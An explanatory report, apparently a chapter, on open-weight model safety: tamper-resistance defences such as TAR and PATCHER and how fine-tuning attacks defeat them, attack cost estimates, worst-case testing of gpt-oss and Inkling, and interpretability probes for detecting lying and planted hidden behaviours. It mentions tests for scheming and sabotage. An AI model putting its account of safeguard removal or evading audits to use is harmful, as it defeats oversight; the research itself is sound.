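The choice of penalty also matters. An obvious option, used in earlier work, is to maximize the attacker's prediction error. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the error rose sharply in the first few steps of the simulated attack but was low for the rest, so the attacker only had to keep going. They got better results by rewarding high entropy, which means the attacked model spreads its probability almost evenly over every possible next token. With this approach, entropy eventually stayed high throughout the simulated attack.

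The table shows their results on the WMDP questions, averaged over 24 to 26 attacks.

| Subject | No safeguard | RMU, after attacks | TAR, after attacks | General knowledge: no safeguard → TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 64.9% | 35.2% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 46.0% | 27.1% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 42.2% | 28.6% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

TAR did much better than unlearning here. It was less effective at protecting refusals. Harmful requests still succeeded 63.9% of the time after attacks, and the conversation score fell from 8.1 to 6.3.

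The model could still be fine-tuned on harmless subjects. Training on economics texts raised the biosecurity-protected model's economics score by 5 points, while its biosecurity score rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. However, fine-tuning data that happens to include some of the forbidden subject can make the model perform poorly at everything.

### The price of simulating an attack

Each update to the weights takes one pass over a batch of examples in ordinary training, but in TAR it includes a simulated attack of 64 steps. Tamirisa and colleagues made 750 updates for the subjects in the table, or 48,000 steps of simulated fine-tuning. A real attacker can easily train for 5,000 steps, and simulating an attack of that length in every update would take 3.75 million steps.

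The team therefore took shortcuts. It reused the intermediate points of each 64-step attack as if they were separate, shorter attacks. It also treated each attack as a fixed shift in the weights, rather than calculating exactly how a small change in the starting weights would alter the attack's course. With these shortcuts, the method could run on eight processors for a model with 8 billion parameters, but a leading open model can be hundreds of times larger.

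The length of the simulated attacks seems to matter. When the team varied it between 8 and 64 steps, models trained against longer attacks resisted tampering for longer in a 1,000-step test.

The harder problem is that a developer can only simulate attacks it has thought of. TAR was less consistent at resisting some fine-tuning methods and settings that it had not trained on. One kind of attack defeated an early version, raising the biosecurity score to 58.7%. After the team added that attack to those used in training, the score fell to 29.7%. Tamirisa and colleagues present this as evidence that developers can patch weaknesses as they find them. That would be more reassuring for a closed model, because its developer can still update it after release.

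### What happened when other people tested the defences

The original version of the TAR paper claimed that the defence resisted up to 5,000 fine-tuning steps. Qi and colleagues reran three of the original attacks on the released model with the original code, repeating each five times with different random seeds. Changing the seed was enough to make the defence fail in some runs.

Qi and colleagues found the same with RepNoise, a defence that pushes activations on harmful requests towards noise. Its developers had reported that the defended model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. At two of the three settings that Qi and colleagues reran, the worst of five runs left the model about as harmful as one with no defence.

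Tamirisa and colleagues traced part of the problem to a bug in a standard software library that had overridden their random seeds. As a result, their tests used data orderings that had already appeared in the defence's training. With the bug corrected, they found that resistance was consistent for 500 steps but varied considerably by 1,000. Their revised paper claims resistance for hundreds of steps.

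In a March 2026 review, Casper and colleagues describe a similar gap across the field. Developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, while the most resistance that outside testers had found was several hundred training steps. Some of this gap comes from the different units, because one step usually processes several examples. At 32 examples per step, 10,000 examples take about 310 steps.

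Qi and colleagues suggest that developers make narrower claims, as the makers of safes do. A safe with a TL-15 rating can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. Buyers can see that the rating doesn't cover explosives.

### TamperBench

To compare defences fairly, researchers need to test them against the same attacks and score them the same way. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) introduced a public toolkit for this and used it on 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. The models had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other teams had released with defences added.

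The team tested each model against nine kinds of tampering. Two fine-tuned the model on harmless data, to imitate accidents. Six used harmful examples, and one left the weights alone and altered the model's activations while it ran. For each pairing of model and attack, the team tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the one that did the most damage. Otherwise, a defence could seem successful only because the tester chose poor settings for the attack.

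The main measure was StrongREJECT, an automated score from 0 to 1 that reflects whether the model complies with a harmful request and how specific and convincing its answer is. The team counted an attack only if the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge and reasoning test, fell by no more than a tenth. Without that limit, some attacks would have looked more dangerous than they were. For instance, the most damaging attack on Qwen3-8B cut its MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%, and a model that impaired is unlikely to be much help with a difficult crime.

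At least one attack raised each of the 21 models' harmfulness scores above 0.74 within this limit. Undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached scores of 0.86 to 0.90. Harmless fine-tuning also raised scores, but by less.

Among the five defended models, TAR lowered the worst-case score by 0.12 compared with the undefended original. But its MMLU-Pro score before any attack was only about 0.18, against 0.45 for the original. Some of that loss came from failing to follow the requested answer format, but most of it came from wrong answers. CRL, which extends circuit breaking, preserved general ability and reduced harmfulness after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26, so it might be worth having for the law firm. Under deliberate attacks, however, its harmfulness averaged 0.85, the same as the undefended model's.

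The team also built seven defences from scratch and applied each to three models. Four ended within 0.04 of the undefended average on both models that had already been post-trained. Two others badly damaged the Llama models' general ability without preventing much harm. TAR reduced the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

Hossain and colleagues then tried a much weaker attack, with 2% harmful data and at most 64 steps, and tuned two of the defences to resist it. One of them, Booster, cut the harmfulness score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Neither tuned defence got any model's score below 0.82 against the full-strength attack.

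These results apply mainly to small models and refusal-based safeguards. The team did not test data filtering. It ran a few attacks on two larger models, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which reached 0.86 and 0.93 under harmful fine-tuning, so there is no sign that size alone makes a model harder to tamper with.

### Why so many defences fail in the same way

The defences in TamperBench work quite differently from one another, so their failures probably have a common cause. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, examined fifteen recent methods and argue that they all assume a limited attacker, such as one who makes only small changes to the weights or trains for only a short time. The developer makes its choices once, before release, and the attacker then sees the finished model and decides how long to train.

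They sort the methods into two strategies. "Anchoring" methods are meant to stop harmful training from making progress. "Self-destruction" methods let it progress but are meant to make the model lose its general ability along the way, so that the attacker ends up with a useless model. One self-destruction method trains the model to answer harmful requests with fluent but irrelevant text. The hope is that training this response away will also damage the model's ability to follow instructions.

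The team tested six methods covering both strategies on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. It used a standard attack, training each model on 9,000 harmful examples for three passes and measuring harmfulness at 21 points. It ran the attack at three training settings for each combination of method and model, for a total of 72 runs. In every run, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, with an average increase of 0.372 on the StrongREJECT scale. On Llama-3.1-8B at the most aggressive setting, all six defended models finished with harmfulness scores within 0.013 of the undefended model's.

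The exceptions were a method called VAA, which kept harmfulness low on one of the four models throughout, and several runs in which the attacker made the model more harmful only by making it less capable. The paper doesn't establish why VAA worked on that model and not on the others. Another paper from May 2026, *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, likewise found that simple attacks defeat published defences.

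### Making longer simulations affordable

If defences fail because they simulate short attacks, one response is to simulate longer ones. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks*, released in June 2026, proposes PATCHER, a way to do this with less compute. PATCHER simulates a 300-step attack and records the total change in the weights, called the attack vector. It then reuses that vector for 1,000 defensive updates, each of which trains the model to give safe answers both with and without the vector added to its weights.

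The full process repeats this 15 times, using 4,500 simulated attack steps for 15,000 defensive updates. Running a new 300-step attack for every update would take 4.5 million steps. Training took 2.25 times as long as ordinary safety training, or 1.55 times as long when the attack and defence ran in parallel on separate processors.

The researchers tested PATCHER on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which they attacked with 200 harmful examples mixed into 800 maths problems. After the attack, the model with PATCHER complied with 18.2%, 18.1% and 26.5% of requests in three harmful sets, compared with 56.0%, 38.8% and 58.6% for the model with ordinary safety training. PATCHER reduced compliance by roughly half to two-thirds, and the model remained just as easy to fine-tune on mathematics.

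The defence was weaker against attacks that were less like those simulated in training. When the harmful examples came from a different public collection, compliance on the first set of requests was 71.4%, only slightly better than the 76.1% with ordinary training. Protection also weakened as the attacker's dataset grew. Simulating more than 300 steps brought diminishing returns, perhaps because real attacks differ from simulated ones in more than length.

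The test attack ran for 2,000 steps of four examples each, so the model processed 8,000 examples in all. At 32 examples per step, that would have been 250 steps, so the 2,000 steps can't be compared directly with the several hundred that earlier defences survived. PATCHER may still be an advance, since the other defences did badly under the same attack. TAR did worse than ordinary safety training, with 91.2% compliance on the first set. But these results come from PATCHER's own developers, and TAR also looked strong when only its developers had tested it.

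Casper and colleagues suggest other approaches, such as starting this kind of training during pretraining, continuing it for much longer, or using more varied attacks. They also say there may be a fundamental limit to how thoroughly any method can suppress knowledge a model already has.

### How much does an attack cost?

Even a defence that withstood thousands of steps might not be much of an obstacle. The most demanding attack described so far is the one in *Deep Ignorance*, where O’Brien and colleagues fine-tuned models for 10,000 steps on about 305 million tokens. A standard estimate of the computation needed for training is

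6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights. For a model with 6.9 billion parameters, this gives 6 × 6.9 billion × 305 million, or about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations.

If a modern data-centre chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and rents for $3 an hour, the 10,000-step attack would take roughly nine hours and cost about $26. Most of the defences in this section failed much sooner. At the same rate, 500 steps would cost little more than a dollar.

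Training the model from scratch on its original 550 billion tokens would cost around $48,000 on the same assumptions, so the attacker saves more than 99.9% of the computing cost by starting from the released weights.

The actual cost would be higher because attacks don't always work the first time. Trying 40 combinations of settings, as Hossain and colleagues did, would bring the cost of the long attack to about $1,000. Larger models also cost more to attack. Using the same number of tokens on Llama 3.1 405B would take over 500 chip-hours, spread across many chips, and cost about $1,500. Neither cost would stop a small company or a well-funded criminal organisation.

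### Are data and expertise the real barrier?

If computing is this cheap, resistance to tampering has to depend on the attacker lacking something else, most likely suitable data or the skill to use it. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much the need for data would limit attackers. This probably depends on what the safeguard protects.

An attacker who wants to remove a model's refusals can easily find training data, which consists of examples of a model complying with harmful requests. Several collections are public because safety researchers use them in their own tests. The examples don't have to be expert or even especially accurate, since their purpose is to make the model more willing to answer.

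An attacker will find it harder to get good training data when the model truly lacks specialist knowledge, as it may after filtering. Unlearning seems to protect much less in this way, because the knowledge returns after so little training that the attacker is mostly recovering what the model still had.

Lack of expertise is a more general obstacle to tampering. Someone who has never trained a model may choose bad settings, ruin its general ability and not understand why. But a defence that stops 99 attackers out of 100 may protect the model only until the remaining one uploads a working copy with its safeguards removed, which everyone else can then download. CBS News found thousands of models on Hugging Face advertised more or less as having their safeguards removed.

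Supporters of these defences reply that partial barriers still deter some people. Qi and colleagues criticise the defences but accept that one might make attacks harder on average even if it offers no worst-case security. Tamirisa and colleagues describe tamper resistance as a supplement to other protections and expect attackers to get around it eventually. A person acting on impulse may give up after one failed attempt, or may not know where to find a modified copy. If model hubs remove such copies promptly, more people will have to modify the model themselves.

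The value of this deterrence depends on the harm. If many people might use a model for fraud or harassment, each one who gives up reduces the total harm. But a single capable group could use a model to help build a biological weapon, and having to run several hundred steps of fine-tuning will not stop such a group.

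## How can a model's risks be tested before release?

A determined group can undo almost any safeguard trained into an open-weight model. Before releasing the weights, the developer therefore needs to know what the model could do if a skilled team removed its safeguards and tried to make it more dangerous. OpenAI tried to find this out for gpt-oss in 2025, as did Thinking Machines Lab for Inkling in 2026. Each concluded that its model would add little to the risk from models already available to download.

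Those conclusions look reasonable for those two models, but the comparison behind them gets easier to pass each time someone releases a stronger model. Very few other developers have published anything similar.

### What a refusal score leaves out

Developers of open models have mostly reported how often their models refuse harmful requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) points out that refusal tests cover only the released version, which an attacker can change.

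OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, for example, included a written test on the stages of creating a biological threat. Human experts score about 20% on it. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer. A version that OpenAI had trained to comply and trained further in biology scored higher than the experts. Anyone who saw only the zero might have thought the model knew nothing about the subject.

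Refusal scores also don't show which models will stay safe. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) lists scores between 98.0% and 99.8% for nine models on StrongREJECT, the test TamperBench also used. Three of the models are closed and six are open, and the open models' scores hold only until somebody fine-tunes them.

A useful test therefore has to estimate what a capable user could turn the model into, which is hard because there are many ways to modify a model. Casper and colleagues note that most research has looked at fine-tuning, although people can also weaken a model's safety by merging it with another model, compressing it or removing some of its parameters. They also worry that developers who expect to be judged only on the shipped version have a reason to add superficial safeguards that raise the score.

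The estimate also goes out of date. A developer tests with the methods available at the time, but the released model stays in circulation for years. Somebody may later write better software for running it as an agent, connect it to a new tool, or use a stronger model to write training examples for it. Casper and colleagues cite work in which a small amount of fine-tuning and longer reasoning made models much more capable than advertised.

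### What OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss do

To find the upper limit of the risk from gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI assumed an attacker with a skilled team, good training infrastructure, specialist data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time. This attacker could not build a similar model from scratch but could do a lot of extra training on gpt-oss.

The team worked with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models. It first trained the model to stop refusing, which brought refusals of unsafe requests close to 0% without hurting the model's general ability, and then used reinforcement learning to make separate versions as capable as possible in biology and in computer security. The team left out AI self-improvement, a third danger that OpenAI tracks, because gpt-oss was far from the company's threshold and a little more training seemed unlikely to change that.

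OpenAI calls that threshold "High". A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, towards making a known biological threat. No benchmark measures this directly, so the team used four tests of skills that somebody would need to make one. It compared the fine-tuned model with OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company had judged to be below High, and with three open models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The team used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse requests, to approximate what an attacker might get from the public version with jailbreaks.

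| Biology test | What it asks for | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against the open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Practical know-how that is hard to look up | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Mistakes in laboratory protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers on the stages of creating a threat | Lower | Within the margin of error of all three |
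| TroubleshootingBench | Why an experiment went wrong | Lower | Clearly higher |

For TroubleshootingBench, a new test, biologists with PhDs wrote out procedures they had used in the laboratory that were not available online, then introduced errors for the model to diagnose. It is probably the hardest of the four tests to pass through wide reading alone, and gpt-oss had its clearest lead over the other open models on it. On ProtocolQA, gpt-oss still fell short of the experts, even though OpenAI had made training data specifically to address that weakness.

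The comparison wasn't quite fair to the other open models, because OpenAI did not fine-tune them or give them the same tools as gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues argue that this strengthens their conclusion where another model matched gpt-oss, since it did so without the extra training or tools. But where gpt-oss scored higher, some of its lead may be due to the extra training.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on risks from biotechnology, collaborated with OpenAI on four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing. It looked a little stronger relative to o3 than it had on OpenAI's own tests.

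OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's pretraining data, and an attacker could put such text back through further pretraining. The team did not test this, but had some indirect evidence that it might make little difference. gpt-oss did about as well in biology as one would expect from OpenAI's o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose data OpenAI hadn't cut in this way, so the cut itself may have had little effect.

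### Hacking ability

To test computer security skills, the team used capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must break into a deliberately vulnerable system and find hidden text. Extra training on 264 easier challenges raised the model's score on professional-level ones only slightly, within the margin of error, and the score stayed below o3's. The team tried several other ways to improve the model's performance, and none added more than four percentage points.

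An attacker can also keep trying. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve three-quarters of them. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching public code for flaws, but probably not while trying to stay unnoticed on a live network.

The team also built five small simulated networks, four easy and one of medium difficulty. No model, including o3, completed any of them without hints. This was good evidence that gpt-oss could not carry out a whole attack by itself, but because every model scored zero, the test couldn't show which was closest to succeeding.

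The reasons gpt-oss failed are more informative than its scores. It ran out of time, mishandled its tools and abandoned approaches that were working. It had never refused these tasks, so removing its refusals did not improve its results. It lacked general competence at long tasks, and training on security problems did little to improve that. But developers work hard on this competence for commercial reasons, so the reassuring result was unlikely to hold for the next generation of models.

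### The decision to release

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes how the company tested whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to High capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach High capability. On the second question, the company found that another open model already scored about as well on most of the biology tests.

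Wallace and colleagues also thank several outsiders for feedback, including SecureBio and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. But OpenAI chose the tests, set the threshold and decided whether to release the model. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, criticise OpenAI for using a "moving target" without external oversight. They add that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable evaluations.

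It is fair to criticize the lack of oversight, but OpenAI did more than any other developer of a leading open model had reported doing. It published enough detail for outsiders to dispute the result, including the test on which gpt-oss was clearly ahead.

### How the comparison points have moved

o3 was not the most capable closed model for long. OpenAI had already treated ChatGPT Agent, which it launched in July 2025, as High in biology. It did the same with GPT-5, as Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records. These decisions don't undo the finding about gpt-oss, because o3 served as an example of a model below the threshold. They do mean that the gap between "below High" and the best closed models was already opening when OpenAI released the weights.

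Open models have changed even more, especially in computer security. In 2025, gpt-oss could not complete an easy simulated network. Less than a year later, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.5 on AISI's 32-step range. Its successor, GLM-5.3, is stronger still. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that it can build complete exploits on its own, as Claude Mythos Preview could about five months earlier. In tests against Google's Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 runs and Mythos Preview in 56, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*.

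Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in showing that open weights are dangerous. But Fasano and colleagues also cite CAISI, which rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. These scores aren't comparable with OpenAI's because the tests are different. Still, a new model could now be far better at hacking than gpt-oss was and easily pass a comparison with the best open model.

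### The assessment of Inkling

Mira Murati's company, Thinking Machines, released Inkling in July 2026. It is an open-weight model with 975 billion parameters that takes in text, images and audio. Murati had faced a similar decision before, as she was at OpenAI in 2019 when it withheld the full version of GPT-2 over fears of misuse (Axios, *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model*, 2026). Axios also notes that opening Inkling doesn't commit her company to opening its later models.

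Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) explains how the company decided whether to release Inkling. Its own staff tested Inkling's knowledge of cyberattacks and of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and its ability to apply that knowledge in realistic settings. They also tested a broad range of harmful requests, including some where the model could use tools. Other tests paired harmful prompts with similar-looking harmless ones, in 17 languages and in text, images and audio. Inkling did about as well as other open models on all these tests.

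Four outside organisations had access before release:

- **Scale AI** looked for general misuse that broke the company's rules for the model.
- **Handshake AI** examined conversations with vulnerable users, on subjects such as suicide and eating disorders.
- **FAR.AI** tried to draw out dangerous abilities in weapons and computer security.
- **Apollo Research** tested for scheming, for sabotage, and for whether the model can tell when somebody is testing it.

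The company also ran a fine-tuning study to find the worst that Inkling could do, and its model card describes tests of versions with refusals suppressed. The company concluded from its testing that the release was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models.

This is easy to believe for hacking, because Inkling scored 63.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line tasks, while GLM-5.2, which people could already download, scored 82.7%. General scores like these are a weaker guide to biological risks. The model card gives the company's conclusions about dangerous abilities but no scores for them, so its readers have to take more on trust than readers of the gpt-oss study did. The programmer Simon Willison also found the card much shorter than he had come to expect from American AI companies.

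Thinking Machines improved on OpenAI's approach in one respect by considering whether Inkling might make an existing dangerous ability easier to use. It calls a finding that a model does not advance the most dangerous abilities "important but not sufficient". A model that handles speech and pictures, or that customers can readily customise, might help people who would have struggled with a more capable model that only reads text. OpenAI's study considered only test scores, though Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that ease of fine-tuning and the rate of false answers might matter too.

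### Small steps add up

Both companies relied on marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what existing models and other tools already make possible. If a model helps somebody plan an attack, but a search engine and an older model would have helped just as much, releasing the model adds little risk.

A rule that compares each new model only with the best existing open model can let risk grow substantially through a series of small steps. Suppose the best open model scores 40 on a 100-point test of some dangerous ability, and developers agree that anyone may release a model that beats the best open model by no more than 3 points. The first release scores 43 and becomes the new best, so the next may score 46. Three more releases raise the best score to 49, 52 and then 55. Everyone has followed the rule, but open models now score 15 points higher than when it began. If the ability becomes seriously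 dangerous at 50, the fourth release crossed that threshold even though it added only 3 points.

A 3-point increase is also hard to detect. Wallace and colleagues say that some of their tests have margins of error several points wide, and gpt-oss's average lead over DeepSeek R1-0528 on SecureBio's tests was only 3 to 5 points. A developer could therefore add 3 points with each release while believing that it adds nothing.

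Wallace and colleagues recognize this danger and say developers should also consider absolute risk, since a series of releases could carry open models to High or beyond without any clear jump. OpenAI's two questions for gpt-oss covered both absolute risk and the increase over existing open models. Developers could also compare each release with the open models available on a fixed date. In the example, the second release would then fail, because it is 6 points above the original 40. Neither remedy does much if only some developers adopt it, because the others will keep raising the level of open models.

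The result also depends on the choice of test. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did far better than GLM-5.3 on Moonshot's own security test. But Tom's Hardware reports that on an Anthropic test of taking full control of a program, GLM-5.3 succeeded 4% of the time and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash never did. A developer whose model was slightly better than GLM-5.3 could say it was well behind the best open model or ahead of it, depending on the test. Chance could also account for part of the difference on the Anthropic test, since the success rates were so low.

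### If others have already released something similar

People who favour release reasonably reply that once a model that scores 55 is available, withholding another with the same score prevents very little harm, because attackers will use the one they have. Withholding it also deprives researchers, businesses and people defending their own networks of a model that might be cheaper or better suited to them. Thinking Machines adds that without strong open models, the expertise to build and run AI could end up in a few companies.

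This argument seems right for a model that is no more useful to an attacker than those already available. But it doesn't justify a release by the first developer to reach 55. GLM-5.3 is the obvious example, at least on the Anthropic test, where DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Kimi K3 scored zero. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai held back the weights for safety testing because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting flaws. It then published them. Every later developer can point to GLM-5.3 when deciding whether to release its own weights.

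Two models with the same score may also cost different amounts to use. Tom's Hardware reports that GLM-5.3-Flash, a lighter version, built a chain of exploits for known bugs at a cost of $20.40. If a larger model could already do this for a hundred times as much, a test that records only success would not show that many more people could now afford it.

The risk of releasing a model also depends on timing. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Holding a model back for a few months can therefore help if defenders use the time, even if others are sure to catch up, but it helps much less once others have caught up. Thinking Machines points out that a developer can also change its mind later, because a model that is too risky to release today may become less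 so as defences improve.

### Tests that arrive after the release

Outsiders mostly test open models after the weights are public. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, found GLM-5.2 on a par with leading American models at investigating attacks and finding flaws. Such findings help defenders decide what to prepare for, but they can't affect a release that has already happened.

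SaferAI, a non-profit, tested the same model, GLM-5.2, on computer security and biology. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, drawing on a TechCrunch report, reports that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on these tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks. Claude refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it.

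The contrast is informative about what each company releases, but the unfinished test also shows why marginal risk can be hard to measure. Because OpenAI owned o3, it could compare gpt-oss with a version of o3 that didn't refuse. An outsider trying to measure how far an open model trails a closed one may be unable to complete the comparison because the closed model refuses the test tasks.

CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 were more favorable. NIST reports that CAISI found the model potentially more robust against jailbreaks than the other Chinese open models it had tested. Both evaluations of GLM-5.2's safeguards tested the model as Z.ai shipped it, so a company can use them to judge what to expect when its own employees and customers use the model, but not to establish a worst case.

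### How many developers report this kind of testing?

Casper and colleagues looked at the ten organisations with the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, among those that released a model in 2025. They read the technical report for each organisation's most popular model or model family. Only the gpt-oss report covered tampering tests. Six reports mentioned choosing or filtering training data for safety, but the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 reports had no more than three sentences on it, and some of the longer passages were about later safety training rather than pretraining data. None mentioned training the model to resist tampering.

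These figures cover only what companies reported, and Casper and colleagues stress that a company may do things it doesn't mention. Their survey also ended in October 2025, before Inkling. Even so, a developer whose worst-case study had reassuring results would have little reason not to report them.

The research firm SemiAnalysis did a much larger count, covering 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. According to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, SemiAnalysis found published safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6%. Nine of the models had results by launch day. For 813, it found no safety disclosure.

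The 3.6% figure is low partly because of how SemiAnalysis counted models. Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) explains that SemiAnalysis included 116 research models alongside 741 meant for products, and did not extend a flagship model's result to its other sizes and versions. A company that tests only its largest model and releases seven smaller ones with it therefore scores one in eight. SemiAnalysis warns against ranking companies by these percentages. It published no equivalent figure for American developers, so the count can't show that Chinese companies disclose less, although leading American developers do publish safety reports for some major models.

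It also found that no major Chinese developer had released a leading text model with public tests of dangerous abilities across computer security, biology and loss of control. Most of the strongest open models are Chinese, so for most of them, outsiders cannot check what the developer knew about these abilities when it released the weights.

CAICT, a Chinese research institute, published safety evaluations of 15 models from three companies in July 2025. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* says that CAICT's tests have found high risks. But most of the results CAICT reports are anonymous, so a company choosing between two models can't tell which did badly.

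American and European readers get more detail, though not always from independent sources. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which grades AI companies on safety, found that more of them were running evaluations and that Z.ai had begun to share more about its process. Its reviewers still thought the tests covered too few risks and the external testers were not truly independent. By the following summer, several large American developers had published fuller safety frameworks, but the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds or didn't make clear who had the authority to decide.

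## What can outsiders learn by looking inside an open model?

Few developers of leading open models publish tests of dangerous abilities, so outsiders often have to test the models themselves. With the weights, they can record a model's internal activity while it answers, change one part of it and run the same test again. This can explain a particular fault or reveal a behaviour that stays hidden in conversation. It is much less useful for showing that a model has no hidden behaviours. In one large experiment, where researchers had planted a hidden behaviour in every model, the best auditing tool missed it in 42% of attempts.

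### What the weights allow

Someone who uses a model through a service sees its answer and perhaps some of its reasoning, but someone with the weights can also record its activations, the numbers it computes while producing the answer. *Jacobian Lens*, a guide from Neuronpedia, a public site for exploring the insides of models, describes an open Qwen model that is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The model answers correctly without writing out any reasoning. It presumably has to identify the animal as a spider first, and the Jacobian lens is a method for reading such unwritten steps from the activations.

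Having the weights also makes a test repeatable, because a downloaded copy stays the same between runs. To get exactly the same output, a second team also needs the same software, settings and random seed. The software can also be wrong. *Introducing: interp-engine* (Lin, 2026) describes checking a new program for reading activations against similar programs on more than 50 models, which uncovered several incorrect outputs from the other programs.

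Anyone with two versions of a model can compare their internals. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which an AI agent compared a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. The agent identified the subject of the fine-tuning significantly more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model. The method requires the original model as well as the modified one, but outsiders can often download both when the weights are open.

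The weights do not include the training data. Researchers can sometimes get a model to repeat passages it has memorised, but they can't recover all of the data. So nobody outside Moonshot can confirm from Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights which hacking material the company removed. The weights also don't include a record of how the developer trained and tested the model. Casper and colleagues argue that a rigorous science of open-model risk needs openness about research, methods and evaluations as well as weights.

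### Training a probe

A probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as its input. To build one that detects lying, a researcher would:

1. Collect examples of the model answering honestly and dishonestly, and label them.
2. Run the model on every example and record the activations at one layer. (A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which works on the output of the one before.)
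3. Train the classifier to tell the two groups apart.
4. Test it on new examples, preferably of a different kind.

The classifier is usually linear, which means that it computes

score = w · x + b

Here x is the list of activations, w is a list of learned weights, one per activation, and b is a constant. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. A higher score means the activations look more like those from the dishonest examples.

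Running probes takes little compute, even on very large models. *vLLM-Lens*, the announcement of a tool for this kind of work, reports testing three lie-detection probes on 371 role-playing examples with Kimi K2.5, a trillion-parameter model. The test took less than four and a half minutes on sixteen H100 processors.

A probe will use any difference that separates the two groups, including ones the researcher didn't intend. If all the dishonest examples came from fiction and the honest ones from encyclopaedias, the probe could learn to detect fiction instead of dishonesty. Testing it on a different kind of example helps catch this. But even a probe that passes the test shows only that the information is present in the activations, not that the model uses it.

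### Rewriting activations as features

A researcher has to know what to look for before training a probe, but can use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to try to list what is in the activations without that knowledge.

A single neuron in a model often responds to several unrelated subjects, which makes it hard to interpret neurons one at a time. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) describes a possible reason, called superposition. A model may represent more concepts than a layer has numbers by giving each concept a direction (a pattern across many numbers) and letting the directions overlap. An SAE is meant to recover those directions.

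It has two parts. An encoder turns the activations into a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero, and a decoder uses the few active features to rebuild the original activations. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, for example, an SAE rewrites 4,096 numbers as about 64,000 features, of which at most 50 or 100 are active at once. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, give the basic training objective, or loss:

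L = ‖x − x̂(f(x))‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₀

- **x** is the list of original activations.
- **f(x)** is the list of features that the encoder produces.
- **x̂(f(x))** is the decoder's attempt to rebuild x from those features.
- **‖x − x̂(f(x))‖²** is the reconstruction error. It adds up the squared differences between the original and rebuilt activations.
- **‖f(x)‖₀** is the number of active features.
- **λ** is the sparsity penalty for each active feature.

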